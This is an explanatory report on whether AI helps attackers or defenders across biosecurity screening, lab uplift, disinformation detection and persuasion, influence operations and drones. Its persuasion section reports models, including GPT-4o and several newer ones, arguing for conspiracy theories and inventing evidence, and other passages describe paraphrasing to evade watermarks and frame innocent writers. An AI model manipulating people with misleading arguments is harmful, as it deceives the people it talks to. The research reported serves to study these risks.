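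The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but far fewer of the rewritten ones. *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story about the study, reports that one tool missed more than 75 percent of the rewritten proteins. Jake Beal, whose team makes one of the tools, had earlier tried 10,000 altered versions of a single toxin. He recalled in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) that they got through easily.

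The researchers kept the flaw secret while the toolmakers worked on patches. It took ten months to go from discovering the flaw to distributing a fix globally, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that the patched tools caught an average of 97 percent of the variants that computer tests rated most likely to work.

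The remaining 3 percent matters less than a 3 percent gap in a computer network would. An attacker who ordered 20 unrelated variants would have about a 46 percent chance of getting at least one through. But the software would probably flag 19 of the 20, and the company would know who had placed the order, while an attacker who tries 20 passwords on a website reveals much less.

It is also unclear whether the variants would have been dangerous. In the follow-up study *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made rewritten versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory. Versions that looked right on a computer did not necessarily keep their activity. They concluded that AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening.

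A buyer might also order a gene in pieces. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cut more than 5,000 of the sequences into fragments and tested four patched tools on them. Two tools did well even with fragments of 50 DNA letters. Of the others, one missed too many fragments and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. The test used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught when intact, so it provides little evidence about the variants that the patched tools missed.

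This is a good result for defenders, who found the flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it. The fix had to reach only the screening tools and the companies that use them, whereas a software patch may have to reach millions of computers. But it works only while dangerous proteins resemble ones already on a list. Wittmann and colleagues warn that a design tool able to make working proteins with very little resemblance to listed ones would defeat all four screening tools. In July they judged that existing design tools mostly couldn't do this. Screening software that predicts what a sequence does, rather than what it looks like, was not ready for use either.

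Real attempts to misuse synthetic DNA seem to be rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA company, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025). He thinks the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero." The figure is reassuring about Twist's customers, but someone with bad intentions has reason to avoid a company known for careful screening.

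### Who can buy DNA without a check

On November 5, 2026, the US government issued its first binding policy on DNA screening. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the user's own lab) from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and check their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *Science*.

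The policy leaves out several groups:

- researchers and companies without federal funding
- buyers and sellers outside the United States
- owners of benchtop synthesizers already in use
- anyone who alters an existing organism without ordering long stretches of DNA

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy in the same article but worried about customers who order very short pieces, which suppliers need not screen. He hopes suppliers will apply the checks to all customers, since they will need the system for federal grantees anyway. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must oversee the policy without a large enough budget for the work.

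The policy also came late. In May 2025 the White House gave itself 90 days to revise or replace an earlier framework, but the deadline passed without new guidance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The new policy, which requires screening, appeared 15 months after that deadline, longer than the ten months scientists had taken to patch the screening software.

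NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close much of the gap. The proposed *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would cover all sellers, including foreign ones, that supply synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment to people in the United States, whoever funds the research. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks access to the American market could lead companies elsewhere to adopt screening without a treaty.

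Nearly all companies have to screen, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if it succeeds, almost a fifth of companies might not do both, so it also wants policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which companies those are.

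Companies that do screen can respond very differently to the same kind of order. NIST placed twelve test orders containing viral sequences, and suppliers processed three of them without any follow-up. Some suppliers may have recognized NIST as a legitimate customer, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of dangerous orders would get through.

### What novices can do with AI in a laboratory

Screening matters less if few people could use the DNA once they had it. AI models now answer questions about laboratory work very well. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. But a person who receives good advice may still contaminate the sample or misread what is happening in the dish.

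The research group Active Site tested this in a trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to work through tasks resembling the steps for making a virus, using a harmless virus and without being taught how to do the tasks.

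| Result | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference in the core tasks was negligible. The difference in growing cells was larger but just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through most procedures, even when they didn't finish.

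The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and novices couldn't always tell that the answers were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video shows what healthy cells look like in a dish and how to hold the equipment, both of which are hard to explain in text.

These results are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into virologists, but weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Participants also got a working laboratory and its supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain.

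AI helped novices much more with tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without biology training answered questions and completed programming tasks about four times as accurately with AI as without it. The contrast suggests that the people in the laboratory were held back more by a lack of practical skill than by a lack of information.

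That obstacle may shrink. People with some training can recognize bad advice and ask better questions, so they may gain more from AI than beginners. Models have also improved a great deal since August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

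Small improvements in attackers' chances could matter because a single success might be a disaster. In an invented example, 20 groups a year try to start a pandemic, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success in ten years is 18 percent. If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 24 percent. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the risk of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial showed a fivefold gain for novices.

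### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, that biology favors attackers, at least as long as defenders rely on vaccines. He says thousands of people already have the skills to assemble some viruses from synthetic DNA but lack a reliable list of viruses that would cause a pandemic. Scientists who search for such viruses to prevent outbreaks could supply that list, and once it is public, any of those thousands could use it.

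A virus copies itself, so an attacker has to make only a small amount, while defenders have to produce a dose for every person they want to protect. An attacker could also release a virus in several places at once, giving it a head start that natural outbreaks rarely have. Esvelt therefore argues that even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come too late for a virus that spread as fast as the Omicron variant of COVID-19.

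His program has three parts. To delay attacks, he proposes a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic viruses, universal DNA screening, and legal liability for laboratories that cause catastrophes. To detect an outbreak early, he would look for any genetic sequence that is rapidly becoming more common, including ones nobody has seen before. To defend people, he would give essential workers protective equipment good enough that they could keep food, water, power and hospitals running, and would install lights that kill germs in the air.

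The think tank IFP also argues for using DNA screening to gain time while others build defenses. It counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security.

Groups that have tried biological attacks provide the best evidence against Esvelt's view of how easy an attack would be. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of money and trained scientists. It attempted several attacks with biological agents and is not known to have killed anyone with them. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Making a germ, keeping it alive and spreading it are separate problems, and a group can fail at any of them.

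Aum's failure is a reason to doubt that thousands of people could start a pandemic today. It is less reassuring about the future, because the cult failed partly through mistakes that a patient expert or a sufficiently good AI adviser might have corrected. Aum also didn't have a virus that could spread from a handful of infected people to the rest of the world.

### Defenses that work against unknown germs

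Esvelt's preferred defenses have an important advantage over vaccines because they work against unidentified germs. A mask that filters particles from the air works even on a virus that someone designed last week. People can also store masks before an attack, which reduces the exposed period to zero for anyone who has one and knows when to put it on.

With early detection, people know when to do that. In wastewater sequencing, a laboratory reads the genetic material in samples of a city's sewage and looks for sequences that keep increasing from week to week. If infections double weekly, detecting an outbreak at a tenth of the size at which it would otherwise be noticed gains about 23 days, far more than the two days AI could have saved on designing Moderna's vaccine. But the system helps only if someone has paid for it in advance and officials act on an unfamiliar signal before many people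 are ill.

Cleaner air can slow an outbreak before anyone detects it. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air, or kill germs with ultraviolet lamps. If half of all infections happened at home and the rest in public buildings, preventing 80 percent of those in public buildings would prevent 40 percent overall. An outbreak in which each sick person would have infected 1.5 others would then shrink, because each would infect only 0.9 on average. If each would have infected 4 others, the number would fall to 2.4, and the outbreak would still grow, though more slowly.

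Clean air alone could stop some diseases but only slow the spread of others. It would do little against germs spread by mosquitoes or food. Ultraviolet lamps that are safe around people also need more testing in ordinary buildings. Esvelt estimates that they could remove more than 90 percent of airborne germs within seconds, but this may prove too optimistic in those settings.

Clean air and masks are also hard to provide to everyone. Clean air is largely a public good, so a landlord who pays for better ventilation gets only a small part of the benefit. Masks need a stockpile, and few governments have matched Britain's effort to supply civilians with gas masks in 1939. But clean air also reduces colds and flu every winter, so a school that installs filters benefits even if no attack ever comes. This makes it easier to justify paying for filters in advance than for a vaccine factory that stands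 idle.

These measures are the best support for the symmetry argument in biology, but AI contributes little to them. They work because someone installs or stores them before the threat appears. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary and also wants more money for vaccine research and for preparing hospitals, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

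### Why scientists warned against mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made. Many of the molecules of life could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the mirror-image molecules, some of which chemists can already build.

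Immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The scientists concluded that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and could spread through the environment.

The scientists also considered defenses against mirror bacteria. Some antibiotics might still work, and chemists might be able to make mirror-image versions of others. Doctors could perhaps save some patients this way, but nobody could treat every wild animal and plant. The scientists therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support the attempt, unless new evidence shows that the bacteria would be safe. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells.

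The warning about mirror cells is a judgment based on theory and on experiments with separate molecules, since testing it directly would mean creating the danger. Some researchers object that a working mirror cell is so far off that restrictions could hold back useful work for little gain. The warning was meant to allow for this concern, so it left room for research on mirror-image molecules, which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

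Restraint was unusually practical for mirror bacteria. The scientists thought that making one would take at least a decade and a large investment, only a few laboratories were working toward it, and medicine would lose little by giving it up. In 2023, Wittmann and Horvitz could only repair the screening, because the programs that could rewrite a toxin were already free to download.

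## Whether detection and correction keep up with AI disinformation

Someone who makes a fake video doesn't have to order anything that a company could screen, so defenders mostly have to respond after the fake exists. They can use detection, which is recognizing that a machine made or altered something; provenance, which is proving where genuine material came from; or correction, which is persuading people to give up a false belief. Each works against different lies. For example, a test for AI won't catch an old video of a real flood posted as today's news, but a record of when it was filmed will show that it is old.

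### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can identify machine-written text. They score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine text and human text. TV is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The best possible score is:

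AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank about one pair in three in the wrong order.

The formula follows from the definition of TV, the largest gap any rule can achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts can catch at most 21 percent of machine texts, and one that wrongly flags 10 percent can catch at most 30 percent. When this ceiling is plotted against the false-alarm rate, the area under the curve is 0.68.

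Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to shrink as models improve. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the larger ones wrote more like people. But they made the calculation possible by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and ignoring differences within each. The proof is solid, but this expectation is less certain. Companies train chatbots to write in a particular style, which can be easy to recognize, but an attacker can train a model to imitate ordinary writers.

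Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that detectors can do much better with more text. Suppose 60 percent of a machine's posts have a feature that only 40 percent of human posts have, and nothing else distinguishes them. For a single post, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. But a detector that reads 100 independent posts from each account and flags accounts where more than 50 have the feature will catch about 97 percent of the machine accounts and wrongly flag fewer than 2 percent of the human ones. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of both results, gives the similar example of deciding whether a bot runs a Twitter account.

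Detection works well against networks of automated accounts, which post in bulk as spammers do. It helps much less with a single forged letter or 20-second recording. An operator can also spread posts across many accounts so that each account gives a detector little text to analyze.

### Detectors on real fakes

The same limit applies to fake pictures, sound and video, often called deepfakes, but so far detectors have mostly failed because researchers trained them on old fakes.

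*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested deepfake detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Open-source detectors had scored close to a perfect AUROC of 1 on the research datasets their makers used. On this material, their average AUROC fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, which left many of them no better than guessing. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78 percent of videos, 89 percent of audio clips and 82 percent of images. Chandra and colleagues estimated that trained human analysts would be right at least 90 percent of the time.

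The material was harder than average because people often uploaded things they couldn't judge for themselves. Detectors also improved with training on part of the collection, after which the best open-source video detector reached 75 percent accuracy. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised a simple image detector to 81 percent by tuning it better, nearly matching the best commercial one.

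Deepfakes continue to change. Older deepfake datasets mostly contain real videos in which someone has swapped or altered a face, while *DF26* (2026) tests detectors on speeches generated entirely by seven AI video generators. The four commercial generators all came out between December 2025 and February 2026. A developer who retrained a detector after each release would barely finish before the next one, and viewers would be exposed to undetected fakes in the meantime. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes updating a detector continually, which would shorten that period but not eliminate it.

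The most recent detection results are poor. *Reality Perception Gap* (November 2026) tested detectors on 10,000 real and fake videos compressed the way social networks compress them. Compression removes many of the faint traces that generators leave, and cheap lenses distort real footage in ways that look like those traces. When allowed to wrongly flag 1 percent of real videos, no detector caught more than 15 percent of the fakes.

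Suppose a platform runs such a detector on a million videos, of which 10,000 are fake. The detector catches 1,500 fakes and misses 8,500. It also flags 9,900 real videos, so about seven out of eight videos it flags are real. The platform couldn't delete videos on that basis, and could hardly ask people to check every flagged video.

The fakes that detectors miss may be the most harmful. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested 19 detectors on fakes based on real footage of events such as wars and disasters. Videos that misled people were also hard for the detectors to identify, and sharing the videos on social networks made detection harder.

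A journalist with one suspicious video and an afternoon to check it can do better. The analysts who labeled the 2024 collection searched for the original source, compared the clip with full-length recordings, and checked whether the lips matched the words. Much of that work is closer to establishing where a video came from than to spotting signs of AI generation.

### Watermarks and signed records

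Developers can make detection easier by having their models leave a hidden mark in their output. In one common method for text, each word (or piece of a word) the model writes determines how the vocabulary is split, seemingly at random, into a green list and a red list, and the model favors green words when choosing the next one. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance, and very rarely 130. A model that favors green words might use 150. Readers won't notice the mark, but someone who knows the lists can detect it by counting the green words.

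A watermark of this kind increases TV by design, so Sadasivan and colleagues' limit no longer rules out a good detector. They cite a test in which the method caught 99.8 percent of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human ones. But when they had another AI model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times, the detection rate fell from 99.3 percent to 9.7 percent. Human raters gave 89 percent of the paraphrases high marks for grammar or text quality and about 70 percent high marks for preserving the content, which is good enough for propaganda, though it would be poor for a contract.

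An attacker can avoid watermarks without paraphrasing by using a model whose developer doesn't add them. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that all the major text generators would have to use watermarks for the method to work. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also turn off a watermark that the software adds as the model writes. Watermarks are therefore most useful for identifying material from people who aren't trying to hide anything.

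Signed records instead identify genuine material. A camera or editing program attaches a note of how and when it made a file, and signs the note with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the file since. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Andreessen proposed this kind of system as an answer to fake videos.

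The signature survives only if every program that handles the file keeps it. Social networks and messaging apps have often removed such data from uploads, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. The signature also can't show that the scene in front of the camera was real, since someone could film a screen that is playing a fake.

Another problem is that a missing signature is a useful warning only when nearly every camera maker and platform has adopted signing. Suppose 1 percent of videos are fake and no fake has a valid signature. If 5 percent of genuine videos are signed, an unsigned video still has only about a 1 percent chance of being fake, so viewers learn almost nothing from the missing signature. If 99 percent of genuine videos are signed, an unsigned video is about as likely to be fake as real. Until adoption is that wide, each company has little reason to go first.

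### Whether AI persuades better with the truth

If a fake gets past the other defenses, someone can still try to change the minds of people who believed it. AI has been surprisingly good at this. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it. After three rounds of discussion, their confidence in the theory had fallen by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

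Other researchers have since found similar effects. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots change minds despite, rather than because of, people knowing they are machines. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who heard ChatGPT was politically biased were less open to its corrections of economic misconceptions.

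The symmetry argument holds only if AI is at least as good at correcting false beliefs as at creating them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) with 3,996 Americans, each of whom chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

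| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the difference between promoting and debunking was not statistically significant, so debunking had no clear advantage on average. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no noticeable difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations.

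Telling the model to be accurate made a large difference. It refused to promote the theory in about 15 percent of conversations and was less convincing in the rest. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which is hard for a fact-checker to correct because each statement is true.

When the researchers told four newer, leading models that they could invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 substantially raised belief in the theories they were supposed to promote. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that favors the truth, but attackers will use a different one.

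Several of the results are more favorable to defenders. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent for promotion. Debunking also had far more effect on what people said they would share. The proportion willing to post in support of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation. It rose by less than 9 points after conversations in which Claude or Grok promoted a theory, and that rise could have been chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe. They measured willingness to post with practice posts, so real behavior might differ.

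Corrections also worked on people whom the AI had just misled. With standard GPT-4o, a second conversation lowered belief to about 3 points below where it had started. But in the experiment, everyone who heard the falsehood also got the correction immediately afterward. Corrections help much less if they reach only a small share of the people misled. Suppose a false story reaches 1,000 people and raises their belief by 12 points, and a chatbot later corrects 100 of them just as successfully. Average belief among the 1,000 is still 10.5 points higher than before the story.

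The largest persuasion experiments give another reason for concern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Conversations changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a written message from the same model did, and more than a third of the effect remained among participants contacted again a month later. Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background, which many people had feared, added less than one percentage point.

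The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, but much of that information became less accurate in the process. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

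Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making so many claims. Honest persuaders therefore give up little by sticking to the truth, but liars aren't at a disadvantage either.

An AI model also doesn't need to be large to be persuasive. The researchers made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger GPT-4o model from 2024 by choosing the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Someone who wants to mislead people therefore doesn't need a leading model and can avoid its safeguards.

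### Undisclosed advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 US midterm elections tested whether viewers would at least know when they were watching AI-made material. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

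By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70 percent of the videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including one of a speech that a Texas Senate candidate never gave.

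Campaigns know how they made their ads, so they can disclose the use of AI without any special technology, but they lacked an obligation to do so. Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the United States has no federal rules on AI in political advertising. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the many ads without a label.

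The spending figures show how quickly campaigns adopted the technology, but not how many voters it misled, because they count an ad with an animated eagle the same as one with a forged confession. They also leave out any ad too convincing for researchers to recognize as AI-generated. To measure the effect on voters, researchers would have to show similar people the same ad with and without a label and compare what they believed afterward.

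### Getting a fake in front of people

Many researchers doubt that better fakes will do much harm by themselves. In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that a small group of people who wanted such stories consumed most of them. On this view, demand limits the spread of disinformation more than supply does, so most additional stories would go unread.

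Distribution is another obstacle for AI disinformation. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) reports that the company had closed several covert influence campaigns, none of which had gained a significant audience by using its services. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped such groups write more and translate better but did not help them get the results to people in a credible way. The persuasion experiments also don't show that AI can attract an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants, doubt that many people would choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot.

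Two influence campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026, one Russian and one Iranian, reached an audience. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The Russian group appears to have controlled a supposed research center in Latin America, using the name of an invented director, Mia Clark. The center's local employees wrote most of its material themselves and seem not to have known whom they worked for. The group also spread fake recordings. In one, from May, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The story spread far enough for the government to deny it.

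The Iranian group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), about a dozen outlets, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles. The group also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered.

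These cases mostly support the view that distribution matters more than production. The mass-produced comments failed, while the articles succeeded because human editors accepted them. OpenAI said the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age." But AI can also help with distribution. Posing convincingly as seven journalists used to take several fluent writers with time to answer editors' emails, and a chatbot now does much of that work. An organization that already has an audience doesn't have this distribution problem. The US campaigns bought airtime and online promotion for their ads.

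OpenAI's ratings measure attention rather than belief. A government may deny a rumor that few people took seriously, and nobody has published an estimate of how many Bolivians believed the recording.

The defense worked, but slowly. The first Iranian article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025, so the group had been publishing for about 15 months when the company exposed it. OpenAI could investigate both groups because they used its closed model, which let it read what they typed. Huo (2026) describes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* how the Russians even used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses. A more careful group would have run an open-weight model on its own computers, where OpenAI could not have seen what it typed.

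### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

The Bolivian government denied a recording that really was fake, but a government caught in a genuine recording could issue the same denial. Such false denials become more plausible as people learn how good fakes have become. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend."

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd at her Detroit airport rally. Thousands of people had attended, and reporters had filmed them from several angles, so journalists could quickly show that the claim was false. Someone with the only recording of a private conversation would have much more trouble proving it was real.

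The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how well politicians can protect their support by calling a real scandal misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, this claim raised support for politicians when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when they had watched it on video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so video may no longer protect as well against such false denials.

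Unreliable detectors make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. If each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of real videos and their mistakes are independent, a politician whose aides submit a genuine clip to 20 detectors has about an 18 percent chance that at least one will call it fake. Sadasivan and colleagues also found that people can cause such mistakes deliberately. Some detectors search a stored record of everything a model has written. A teacher who wanted to accuse an innocent student could ask the model to paraphrase the student's essay, and the detector would then match the original to the paraphrase and label it machine-written. This method worked every time the researchers tried it, and an official could use it to discredit a leaked memo.

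Better video generators therefore help liars in two ways, and a better detector would help against either only if the public trusted it. Signed records are more promising, though few cameras produce them. A witness who films police beating someone can use the signature to show that nobody has altered the file. But the witness must already own a phone that signs its recordings, and may worry that the record will help the police identify who was filming.

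## Whether defense against autonomous drones is affordable and sufficient

Unlike a fake recording, which does harm only if people believe it, a drone carrying explosives harms whoever it hits, so defenders have to stop it before it arrives. They have to pay for each interception, and an attacker who can keep launching drones may exhaust a defense that worked well at first.

### What drones can do without a pilot

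People call drones "autonomous" even when they leave very different amounts of work to software:

| Type | What a person does | What software does | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown | Steers until impact | Keeps the drone stable | The pilot loses control |
| Preset route | Enters the target's coordinates | Follows satellite signals to the target | The drone may go off course |
| Last-mile targeting | Picks a target on a screen | Steers the final stretch | Little, once the drone has locked on |
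| Fully autonomous | Launches the drone | Finds, chooses and attacks a target | Little, if it also navigates by camera |

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by watching video from an onboard camera. The Kyiv Independent reports that last-mile targeting is fairly standard on them, and one Ukrainian company sells a camera module with the necessary AI for about $70. Similar modules also fit long-range drones, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

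Early versions of AI targeting were unreliable. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian drone locked onto an armored vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and had trouble following a vehicle over rough ground.

It is unclear whether anyone has used a fully autonomous drone to kill. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses one drone developer's claim that in mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar and killed some without a human decision. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim and officially doesn't field such weapons. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer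 robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that each ability a fully autonomous weapon needs existed separately, but that nobody had yet combined them all in one weapon. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russia is also moving toward autonomous decisions step by step.

### From jamming to interceptor drones

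A jammer drowns out the radio signals a drone depends on. It was the cheapest defense because one transmitter affects every drone in range and uses no ammunition.

Russia and Ukraine first got around jamming on the front line with fiber-optic drones. These drones unwind a thin glass fiber as they fly, and the pilot's commands travel along it, where a jammer can't reach them. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies turned to these drones in 2024 and early 2025, after they had trouble with AI guidance. But the fiber can snag and its length limits the drone's range, problems that onboard guidance doesn't have.

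In 2022 Russia began using the Shahed, a long-range, propeller-driven Iranian attack drone, and it now builds its own versions, called Gerans. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces how Russian engineers responded to jamming by adding elements to the antenna that receives satellite signals. An antenna with four elements can resist three sources of interference, and one with eight can resist seven. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent that May, a rise that Russian engineers apparently blamed on a flaw in one antenna's design. By January 2025 Gerans carried a better design, and by March some had antennas with 16 elements.

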